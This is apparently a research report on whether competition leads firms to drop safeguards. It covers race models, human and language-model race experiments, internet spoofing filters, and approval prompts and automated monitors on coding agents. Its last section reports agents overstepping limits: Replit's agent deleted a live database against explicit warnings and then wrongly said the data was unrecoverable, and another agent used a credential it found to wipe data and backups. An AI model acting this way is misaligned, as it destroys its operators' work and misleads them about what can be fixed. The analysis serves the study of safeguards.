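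Suppose each firm has a top speed of 1 and safety advances at 0.5. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 1 for each unit of its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If a firm keeps pace with safety while its rival races, its profit grows more slowly than if it raced too, by (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1. The outcome depends on how the hazard of outpacing safety compares with 0.5 and 1.

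| Hazard rate | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They race, because the extra growth is worth the danger to both |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | They race if each expects the other to race, and pace themselves if each expects restraint |
| Above 1 | Keeping pace with safety is stable, and an unconditional race is not |

In the middle range, both firms prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, which is the position of a firm in this range.

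The firms in this model lose only their own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also bore some of society's losses. This supports the hypothesis, since some races could be avoided if firms bore more of the losses. Yet the firms can race even when the disaster would wipe them out.

Restraint in the middle range also requires firms to notice quickly when a rival speeds up. A developer can work on an internal model for months before releasing it, and the longer its rivals take to notice, the bigger the lead it can build before they respond. Outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten this delay.

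*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart after they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may continue until the disaster happens. The same can happen if each firm doubts that its rival is rational enough to stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

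### Competition that pays for safety

Competition can also increase spending on safety. In Tsoy's model, this happens among businesses that use the same developer's chatbot, because a business that prevents accidents takes customers from the others. The business benefits from this shift, but the industry as a whole gains little.

If five firms offer moderately similar services, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that a small reduction in one firm's accident costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that firm as to all five together. With two firms, the ratio is about 1.3. Competition for customers therefore encourages safety in Tsoy's model, whereas the contest in Gan's model encourages speed. A firm in Tsoy's model can make its chatbot safer without delaying anything, and doing so lowers its own costs.

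Tsoy finds that even in this setting, more competition can reduce total safety investment. This is because competition reduces each firm's sales and profits, and a firm that sells less gains less from making each sale safer.

In the main version of the model, the developer that supplies the chatbot bears none of the accident costs and gains from safety only through the fees it negotiates with each customer separately. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, customers pay by subscription and do some safety training of their own, and the developer must collect four times as much safety data to double the data's effect. The developer then collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise everyone's combined profit. The customers would be willing to pay for more if they could act together. The market supplies too little of this safeguard even though it protects paying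 customers who know its value.

### How large a prize outweighs the operator's own loss

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares a firm's own loss from an unsafe product with the value of being first. In the model, two firms each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it and release it later. If the product is unsafe, the firm that released it bears part of the harm and society bears the rest. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

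Suppose a safe product earns $1 billion per period for a single seller, and each of two firms has a product with a 20% chance of being unsafe. Testing would reveal every fault, but a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market. If an unsafe release would cost the firm $4.5 billion, releasing now brings an expected loss of $100 million in the first period (80% of $1 billion minus 20% of $4.5 billion). The firms would do better collectively if both waited. But if the chance that both products are safe is 72%, the extra 20 points of market share are worth $144 million to a firm that goes first. This exceeds the expected loss, so each firm releases early whatever the other does.

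If an accident costs $5 billion, the expected loss is $200 million, and a firm no longer wants to release early alone. But if its rival releases early, the two would share the market and the cost of an accident, which halves each firm's expected loss to $100 million and makes it worthwhile to release early too. There are then two stable outcomes: both firms wait, or both release early. If an accident costs $6 billion, each firm waits regardless of what the other does.

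The firm is therefore more likely to keep the safeguard, here a period of testing, when the harm would cost the firm itself more. But it does not take the total harm to society into account. If $4.5 billion were the entire harm, the firm would bear all of it and still skip the test.

Competition can also make firms too cautious. When two products are likely to have the same faults and testing is unreliable, a firm can best learn whether its product is safe by watching a rival release first. Each firm then has a reason to wait, and Choi and colleagues find cases in which fewer firms release early than would maximise their joint profit.

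Gan's table suggests how much a higher private share might achieve in a race with far more at stake. When each lab counts all the danger it adds to the industry, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%. The common rule lowers it to 6%, and the difference between 33% and 6% is due to the prize. In the 25% scenario, counting all the danger lowers the risk to about 8%, close to the common rule's 4%. The hypothesis should therefore hold best where being first is worth little compared with the operator's own loss.

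These models treat safety as a single quantity, or as a choice of speed or release date, so they can't show directly whether a company would drop a safeguard that protects itself before one that protects outsiders. Their logic does suggest that the time a safeguard takes matters as much as whom it protects. A spending limit on an AI agent takes its operator almost no time and prevents losses the operator would notice at once, so competition gives the operator little reason to remove it. Competition is much more likely to make a company cut six months of testing, even if the testing is for a catastrophe that would destroy the company.

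## Experiments in which players risk only their own loss

In Han and colleagues' race model, players skip precautions even when accidents harm only themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people do the same. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one anonymous opponent. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half.

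Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. If both players chose the safe move, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose the unsafe move, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The player ahead at the end won a much larger prize of 100 units (£2), and tied players split it. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds.

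Only the player who took a risk could suffer from it. A player's chance of a setback was the fraction of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the condition. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds ran a 30% risk. Players who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race, but only winners and tied players could have one, so a player who finished behind kept their small earnings however many unsafe moves they had made.

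### A nine-round race at the highest risk

In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who makes nine safe moves earns 9 units and half the prize, or 59 in total. A player who makes a single unsafe move wins the race by half a step and earns 110.4 units, but has a 10% chance of losing them all, so the expected payoff is 99.4.

| Unsafe moves | Earnings without a setback | Chance of a setback | Expected payoff |
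|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0 | 0% | 59.0 |
| 1 | 110.4 | 10% | 99.4 |
| 2 | 111.8 | 20% | 89.4 |
| 4 | 114.6 | 40% | 68.8 |
| 5 | 116.0 | 50% | 58.0 |
| 9 | 121.6 | 90% | 12.2 |

A player gains from a small cut in safety here, even though the player bears the whole risk. The first unsafe move turns a tie into a win, which is worth 50 units. Each later unsafe move adds only 1.4 units and raises the risk by another ten points. An operator in this position has reason to drop one safeguard and keep most of the others.

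The calculation changes if the opponent responds. Two players who always choose Unsafe tie, and at 90% maximum risk each can expect 6.8 units, compared with 59 if both had stayed safe. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, a player does better by playing Safe once and then matching the opponent's moves. That player finishes half a step behind, never faces a setback and keeps 16.6 units.

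### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected participants to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected participants' general taste for risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. They measured that taste beforehand by having participants pick one of six coin-flip gambles. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% condition and 56.4% in the 90% condition, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

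At those rates, a typical winner's chance of losing everything was about 33% in one condition and 51% in the other. The hypothesis implies that people take more care as their own expected loss grows, but these players did not. However, the groups were too small to rule out a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction.

The 10% condition gives the hypothesis some support. Participants there chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, about eight points more than in the other two conditions, and the difference was just statistically significant. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this condition after seeing how people behaved in the first two, and ran it later with a different mix of people: 69% were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and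 taste for risk. It is also small given that the maximum risk rises sixfold between the 10% and 60% conditions. Dropping precautions at 10% is hardly a mistake anyway, because two players who always choose Unsafe can expect to earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe (61 units against 59).

### The opponent's last move

Because the predictions had failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponent. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of an unsafe move in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. In a second model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of significance.

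The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe in the next round. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis controlled for each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it did not. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate had the opposite sign. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, though this association was also weaker in the fuller models.

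All these patterns are associations, and they do not establish that players copy their opponents, because an opponent's last move is partly a reaction to what the player did earlier. If players do copy, an operator may drop a self-protecting safeguard because a rival has dropped one, even though the operator's own risk has not changed.

The experiment also can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition, because everyone competed for the same prize. Unsafe moves paid more in every round, so some people would presumably have chosen them even without a race.

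### The same race with language models

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reported on the same race with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as players. The models played differently from one another. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human figure of 56%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

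Some of the models responded to their own risk far more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, but did so 72% of the time at 60% and 54% at 90%. Claude Opus 5 went from almost always choosing Unsafe at the lowest risk to almost never at the highest. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level.

These choices are weak evidence of strategy. Pham and colleagues also tested how well Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. The seven models may well be better at this, but making a plausible series of moves doesn't prove that they are.

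Pham and colleagues also told some models that their company's executive was cautious or fond of risk. The boldest description raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points over the most cautious one, depending on the model. People's own taste for risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played.

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, as economic theory might suggest it would. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of more competitors.

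### Earlier contests

Older experiments give better evidence that people take risks when they are behind. In *Sharing or gambling* (2020), participants decided whether to split a sum of money with another person or let chance give all of it to one of them. Participants who started out worse off than the other person gambled much more often than people making the same decision alone.

The kind of risk people take also depends on their rank. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) describes an experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler in which people chose investments while they could see how they ranked. Those behind preferred investments with a small chance of a large gain, while those ahead moved towards investments with a small chance of a large loss. Dropping a safeguard against a rare disaster resembles the leaders' choice, since it brings a steady saving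 with a small chance of ruin. On this evidence, a company that is ahead might be as tempted to drop that kind of safeguard as the companies behind it.

Being behind does not always make people bolder. In the imagined contests in *Preferences for rank in competition*, people sought risk in second place but avoided it in second-to-last place. A two-player race can't separate the wish to come first from the fear of coming last. Filippin and Gioia (2017), in *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour*, found that men who lost a tournament took fewer risks afterwards than men given the same low payment at random. But the losers could no longer catch up, whereas a company trailing in a race still can.

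### When someone else bears the loss

The AI race experiments had no third party, so they can't show whether people protect themselves more reliably than they protect others. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2012) included a real victim but no rivals. In each of ten periods, a participant with 40 units could pay 1 unit to cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An accident cost another participant everything they had, either 30 or 50 units.

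Participants paid for safety in 52% of decisions when they owed the victim nothing, 67% when they had to compensate the victim as far as their money allowed, and 71% when they owed compensation only if they had not paid for safety. A purely selfish person would never have paid in the first case and would always have paid in the other two. Bearing the loss therefore made people more careful, as the hypothesis predicts, but they still paid to protect a stranger about half the time when they owed nothing.

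Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013) found a larger effect in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*. Participants could spend up to 50 cents to reduce the chance of losing 100 cents, and each cent spent lowered that chance by two percentage points. On average, they spent 88% of the maximum when they bore the loss alone and 57% when four people shared every loss equally.

Sharing also made people less willing to pay over time. The proportion who spent nothing rose from 10% in the first round to 27% in the tenth, and people spent less after other members of their group had suffered losses. Angelova and colleagues saw no such decline over their ten periods, perhaps because participants never learned who had paid for safety and had no shared pot to cause resentment. If people do become less concerned for others as they see each other being careless, a short experiment will overstate how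 long people maintain safeguards that protect others.

In *Risking Other People's Money* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2020), participants made risky decisions on behalf of other people, and some earned more if they outperformed a competitor. The 2013 working paper reports that these tournament rewards led people to expose others to more risk. They showed little concern for the people whose money was at stake, although the more altruistic ones held back somewhat. This is direct evidence that competition weakens protection for others. To test the hypothesis, a researcher would also need to know how far the same rewards weaken people's protection of themselves.

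### An experiment that would compare them

The race designed by Fernández Domingos and Han needs only a few changes to make that comparison. Each participant, including a bystander who makes no decisions, would start with a separate 100 units. Each unsafe move in a nine-round race would add ten percentage points to the chance that someone loses those 100 units. The loss would fall on the player who made the move in one version, the opponent in another, and the bystander in a third. The size of the prize would also vary, and some races would have no prize.

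The prize has to be the right size. A player who first makes an unsafe move against a safe opponent gains 1.4 units plus half the prize, but the move adds an expected loss of 10 units. The table compares a player who bears that loss with one who leaves it to a bystander and values the bystander's money half as much as their own.

| Prize | Gain from first unsafe move | Player bears the loss | Bystander bears the loss |
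|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | Safe | Safe |
| 10 | 6.4 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 100 | 51.4 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

If the hypothesis is right, people should stop protecting the bystander at a lower prize than it takes for them to stop protecting themselves. Testing only the original prize of 100 might show no difference, because that prize outweighs the loss whoever bears it. A player who cared nothing for the bystander would choose Unsafe even with no prize, so there would be no safeguard for competition to remove.

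The experiment would need several times as many participants as the original. With about 100 people per condition, Fernández Domingos and Han could only just detect a difference of eight percentage points, and the new experiment would have to detect a difference between two such differences. The players would still be volunteers risking a few pounds, whereas the network operators in a randomised trial of internet filtering were making decisions about real networks.

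## Internet filtering that protects other networks: measurements and a field trial

Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and its destination. Routers need only the destination address to deliver a packet, so a computer can put another machine's address in place of its own, like a false return address on a letter. Attackers use forged packets to flood a victim with traffic. They send small requests to many servers with the victim's address as the sender, and the servers send their much larger replies to the victim.

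Source address validation stops the forgery at the sending network. A network knows which addresses it has assigned, so its routers can drop any outgoing packet that carries a different sender address. Engineers have recommended this since 2000, but the operator pays for the filter, and the victims it protects are on other networks. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019) point out in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* that a network with the filter can still receive forged packets and suffer attacks. A mistake in the settings can also block customers' legitimate traffic, according to the *Spoofer* page of CAIDA, the research centre that runs the best-known test of such filtering.

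A network can make a similar check on incoming packets. A packet that arrives from outside with a sender address from inside is almost certainly forged. Dropping it protects the network's own machines, which often give inside addresses more access than outside ones. For example, many networks run a server that looks up website addresses only for their own users, and a forged packet can get an outsider's request past that restriction. Researchers writing for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, warn that this makes other attacks worse, including one that plants false records in the server.

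By the removal test, the outbound filter protects other networks, while the inbound filter mostly protects the operator's own network. Both depend on router settings that the same operator controls, so they are unusually well suited to comparison.

### How researchers test a network

The Spoofer project has relied on volunteers since 2005. A volunteer's computer sends packets with forged sender addresses to servers that the researchers control. If the packets arrive, that part of the network has no outbound filter. To test for an inbound filter, a server sends the computer a packet that appears to come from a neighbouring address, and the computer reports whether the packet arrived.

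Home and office routers complicate the measurements because they usually share one public address among several devices. Such a router often blocks or rewrites forged addresses, which hides whether the internet provider filters them. It also makes the inbound test impossible. The fairest comparison therefore excludes connections behind these routers. With those excluded, Luckie and colleagues found that 30.5% of networks let forged packets out from at least some of their addresses in the year to August 2019, while 67.0% let them in. These figures, like those below, are for IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems.

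CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, a running count of the past year's tests, shows that 202 of 777 networks (26%) let forged packets out. In one week of tests in May 2006, 20% did. Different volunteers test different networks each year, so these figures don't establish whether outbound filtering has become more or less common.

Volunteers may also come from better-run networks than average. *OSAVRoute* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test outbound filtering without volunteers. Some faulty devices forward packets to a new destination but keep the original sender's address, which creates a forged packet inside the network. The researchers sent packets to these devices and traced whether the forged packets left the network. In spring 2025, 84.2% of the 3,310 networks they tested had no outbound filter. Networks with faulty devices are probably worse run than most, so the true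 figure may lie between this one and Spoofer's.

### Comparing the two filters

Korczyński, Nosyk and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Forget to Lock the Front Door!*, measured inbound filtering across the whole internet. They sent lookup requests to each network from outside, with a forged sender address from inside it. If a server in the network acted on a request, the forged packet had got through. This happened in 32,673 networks, roughly half of those on the internet at the time.

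In January 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues combined several methods to measure both filters (*Source Address Validation Deployment Status*). The table shows the share of networks, and of smaller blocks of addresses within them, where filtering was absent or incomplete.

| Measurement | Unit | Outbound gaps | Inbound gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luckie and colleagues, year to August 2019 | Networks | 30.5% | 67.0% |
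| Luckie and colleagues, year to August 2019 | Blocks | 14.9% | 42.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Networks | 89% | 96% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Blocks | 89% | 76% |

The 2019 result counts against the hypothesis. One group of volunteers tested both filters with the same program, and the filter that protects the operator was missing more than twice as often as the one that protects other networks.

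The 2026 figures are harder to interpret because the inbound and outbound samples differ. Inbound filtering looks worse than outbound when counted by network, but the researchers tested about 20 blocks per network for inbound gaps and fewer than three for outbound gaps, so they had many more chances to find an inbound gap. It looks better when counted by block, but much of the outbound sample comes from networks with faulty devices. Brazil alone supplied 2,210 of the outbound blocks, and few of those had a filter.

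Comparing the filters within countries removes part of this distortion. Ten countries appear in both of the survey's national rankings, and outbound filtering is more common in four of them, including the United States (42% of blocks, against 25% for inbound). Inbound filtering is more common in the other six, including Brazil (23% of blocks, against 4% for outbound). So even in the newer data, inbound filtering is not consistently more common, although it protects the operator.

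### Why operators neglect their own protection

One possible reason is that the operator bears most of the loss but the loss is small. A missing inbound filter does harm only if an attacker finds the gap and a second weakness behind it, such as a server that trusts insiders. If the expected loss is less than the cost of the engineers' time, the operator has no selfish reason to install the filter.

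Operators may also hear less about gaps in their inbound filtering. CAIDA names networks that let forged packets out, but it spares operators the same embarrassment over inbound results, which it keeps private because attackers could use them to find vulnerable networks.

Default settings probably also matter. Routers generally ship with source address validation switched off, so new equipment can open a gap that the network's operator doesn't know about. Luckie and colleagues noticed that engineers who set up temporary networks for internet industry conferences often forgot the outbound filter. The engineers added it when told, then forgot it again at the next meeting a few months later.

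Equipment defaults can also protect other networks. The technical standard for cable modems includes a way to tie each customer to a single address, which stops forged packets from leaving the network. This may partly explain why outbound filtering was more common than inbound filtering in the 2019 data. If so, some operators protect other networks because of how their equipment works, without ever considering whether it is worth doing.

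### Telling operators about the gap

Between 2016 and 2018, Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the outbound test, and these emails could also mention inbound gaps. From April 2018, the project also named failing networks every month on public mailing lists for network operators. By August 2019, the researchers had seen 587 cases in which a connection that once let forged packets out had begun to block them. But they saw fixes in only 352 blocks of IPv4 addresses and no sign of a fix in 4,480 others.

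Fixes to outbound filtering did not increase after the researchers sent a large batch of private emails, but they doubled from about 11 a month to 22 when the public naming began. Inbound fixes fell to one a month when the private emails stopped. This suggests that operators acted on private warnings about their own exposure and ignored those about danger to others, as the hypothesis predicts. The evidence is thin because there were only 87 inbound fixes, and a burst of them began in April 2019 for reasons unconnected with the project.

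Some operators took years to act, and public naming may not be what prompted them. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025), which went to North American operators, lists a network called ACS-INTERNET that had first failed a test in September 2016. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists it among six networks that had apparently fixed the fault.

### The randomised trial

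These counts cannot show that the messages caused the fixes, because the project had no control group. Lone, Frik and colleagues ran a trial with one, reported in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (2022). They scanned the internet for faulty forwarding devices and identified 2,320 operators in 118 countries whose networks let forged packets out. They did not contact 345 of these operators and tried to contact the rest in October 2020. In December they sent a second message about networks that still had the fault, and kept scanning until the end of February 2021.

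The researchers emailed some operators directly, asked national computer emergency teams to contact others, and named a third group on public mailing lists. In Brazil, the national internet body NIC.br sent some of the emails itself, in Portuguese.

They also varied the wording of the private messages. The plain version described the fault and linked to instructions for fixing it. A second version added that 75% of the world's operators already had the filter. A third told operators that they suffered fewer attacks because other networks filtered, and asked them to filter in return.

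| Message | Operators | Apparent fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 345 | 112 | 32.5% |
| Plain | 637 | 206 | 32.3% |
| Most operators already filter | 472 | 150 | 31.8% |
| Return the favour | 539 | 175 | 32.5% |

No version of the message made a detectable difference. The margins of error allow for a benefit of about six percentage points, but not for the large effect that the earlier campaign seemed to have. Since about a third of operators apparently fixed the fault without any message, some of the fixes that followed the earlier campaign would probably have happened anyway.

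Public naming did slightly better in Brazil, where operators on the mailing list fixed the fault about 10% more often than those who received nothing. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), but the researchers had compared many groups and judged that chance could plausibly explain it.

The scans could not always distinguish a repaired network from one whose faulty device had been replaced or switched off, so the true repair rate was probably below a third in every group. Random assignment spreads this error evenly across the groups, but the error still makes a small effect harder to detect.

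Only 32 operators answered a follow-up survey, but 90% of them already knew that their network lacked the filter, so ignorance of the fault does not seem to explain the result. When asked why it was missing, 30% said they lacked the technical knowledge, 30% said they lacked the time and 18% said they feared disrupting their service.

The messages gave operators information and put some social pressure on them, but did not change the consequences they faced for not having a filter. The hypothesis predicts a weak response in that case. However, no operator in the trial received a message about inbound filtering alone, so the trial can't show whether operators would have done more to protect themselves.

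An earlier study by Cetin and colleagues, which Lone and colleagues describe, suggests that people are more likely to act when inaction affects them personally. Internet providers quarantined customers whose devices attackers could use to flood other people with traffic, restricting those customers' connections. About 87% of them fixed their devices, although the devices posed no risk to them and they could easily have left the quarantine without doing so.

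### Which providers filter

*SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) looked for characteristics of internet providers that could explain poor outbound filtering, measured as the share of a provider's addresses that allowed forgery. It studied 250 providers in 61 countries, all with at least some unfiltered addresses.

Larger networks generally had larger gaps, probably because their operators must set up filters in more places. Gaps were also larger in countries with less developed communications technology, and at providers with more open servers that attackers can use to enlarge a flood of traffic. This last result suggests some operators neglect several precautions that protect outsiders.

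Subscription prices and revenue made no detectable difference. If price competition were leading providers to drop the filter, one might expect cheaper providers to have larger gaps. But a provider can also charge less because it operates in a poor country or runs efficiently, and the researchers lacked financial data for 68 of the 250 providers.

Providers that took part in a system called RPKI had gaps about 30% smaller. RPKI lets a network register its addresses with a digital signature, so that other networks can recognise a false claim to them. Without this check, a hijacker can claim the addresses and divert traffic meant for their owner. Registering addresses mainly protects their owner, while checking other networks' claims protects both those networks and the checker's own customers.

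Registration and checking make a less useful comparison than the two filters, because registering achieves nothing unless other networks check. One operator in the 2022 trial replied that it would turn to outbound filtering after finishing with RPKI. That order fits the hypothesis, but it is a single case. In another case, a provider began rejecting its customers' invalid claims. The owners of the addresses were then losing traffic because of the errors, so they had their own reason to correct their records, and did so.

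### Similarities to AI safeguards, and the missing race

Most customers cannot see whether a network has an outbound filter or an AI model has a misuse filter, and victims can rarely trace an attack to the company that omitted the filter. One operator's filter also achieves little if attackers can go elsewhere. They can send forged packets to the whole internet from a single unfiltered network, just as people refused by other AI models can turn to a single model without misuse filters.

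Network operators have also made voluntary promises, as AI companies have. Members of a programme called MANRS can publicly commit to outbound filtering. In the 2019 data, 11% of members' networks failed tests that the members had probably run themselves, while 25% failed tests that more likely came from visitors, about the same share as among networks in general. More recent measurements by OSAVRoute showed that members were more likely than other networks to filter. The programme may have improved, or it may attract operators that already filter.

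Some companies profit from the harm that outbound filters prevent. Many cloud providers, for example, sell protection against floods of traffic. Luckie and colleagues heard that cloud providers had persuaded the US government to drop a filtering requirement because it was "too hard to implement". This account is anecdotal, but it shows how an operator could gain from the absence of a safeguard.

The largest difference from AI is that network operators are not racing for a large prize. A provider that leaves out a filter saves some engineers' time, but it doesn't launch a product months earlier or gain a lasting lead over its rivals, so Δw in the decision rule is close to zero. These measurements therefore show how operators respond to private and external losses when competition adds little pressure. They also mostly concern safeguards that operators never adopted, whereas the hypothesis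 is about which safeguards survive.

Many operators leave out a filter that would protect their own machines, and lack of time, lack of expertise and default settings explain this better than competition does. A leading AI developer is less likely to overlook its own protection in this way, because it has specialist security staff and much more to lose if its model is stolen. A small firm that runs someone else's AI agent may be more like a small internet provider.

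## How firms and users treat safeguards on their own AI agents

A firm that lets an AI agent work on its own files and accounts bears much of the loss from the agent's mistakes, and it also decides which of the agent's safeguards to keep. Coding agents, which write and run software, offer the most direct evidence of what firms choose, because the agents' makers record how people use them.

An approval prompt makes the agent wait for a person's permission before it acts. An isolated workspace confines the agent to one project's files. According to *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in such a space with no network access unless the user allows it. Backups let the owner restore what an agent destroys. Firms can also limit an agent's permissions and defend it against prompt injection. Approval prompts take the most time, because somebody has to answer each one while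 the agent waits. If people value speed above protection, they will probably drop these prompts first.

### How often people let agents run without asking

The figures in the table cover Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a February study of people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The rest come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August announcement.

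| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Sessions with no manual approval, users with fewer than 50 sessions | About 20% |
| Sessions with no manual approval, users with 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Approval prompts that users accepted | 97% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts switched off | 25% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, June 2026 | 49.5% |

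Until August 2026 Claude Code asked for approval by default, so people who ran it without approval prompts had chosen to turn them off. Experienced users did this about twice as often as new ones. This doesn't prove that individuals become more trusting over time, because people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about one percentage point a week, and many of the rules covered very broad classes of command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly broad rules among a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI.

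Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that they move from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. But users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), and watching does little to prevent a deletion that takes seconds.

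Anthropic's study also covers businesses that build their own agents on its models. In a random sample of 998,481 actions, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions, with a share of 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Claude classified the actions from the text of each exchange, and it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. It also couldn't detect safeguards outside the exchange, such as a later human review. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in commercial use tend to be simple and to work under human supervision.

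### What approval prompts catch

A 97% acceptance rate might mean that nearly all commands are harmless. To find out, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and one prompt in each session showed an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands.

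The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at stake, so the experiment leaves out the private loss that should make an operator careful. People guarding their own live database may read prompts more closely. Claude Code users do read some things closely, since they reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work.

Anthropic also had a product to promote. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It conceded that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

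Real sessions showed the same pattern as the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

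A firm can lose little by removing approval prompts if people accept them by habit. Suppose a developer who costs the firm $90 an hour spends ten seconds on each of 100 prompts a day, which comes to about $25. If one command in 100,000 would destroy $50,000 of work, the average loss without any safeguard is $50 a day. Prompts that stop 13.6% of those commands save about $7 a day, so the firm does better without them even though it bears the whole loss. A check that stops 89% of the commands saves about $45 a day.

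### Accidents in which the operator lost

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software from plain descriptions. The agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr says that the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,190 company records, despite eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin the data could not be recovered, but he restored it himself.

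The missing safeguard was a separate test database. Lemkin went without it because he assumed it existed, not to save time. Some network operators similarly don't know that their new routers lack a filter. Replit responded by separating test and live databases automatically, improving its tools for restoring data and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. Replit's documentation still describes the separation, but SaaStr complained that users still had no way to enforce a complete freeze on changes.

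PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage after an agent erased the data and its backups with a single command. The agent had searched a developer's computer and found a digital key that gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider.

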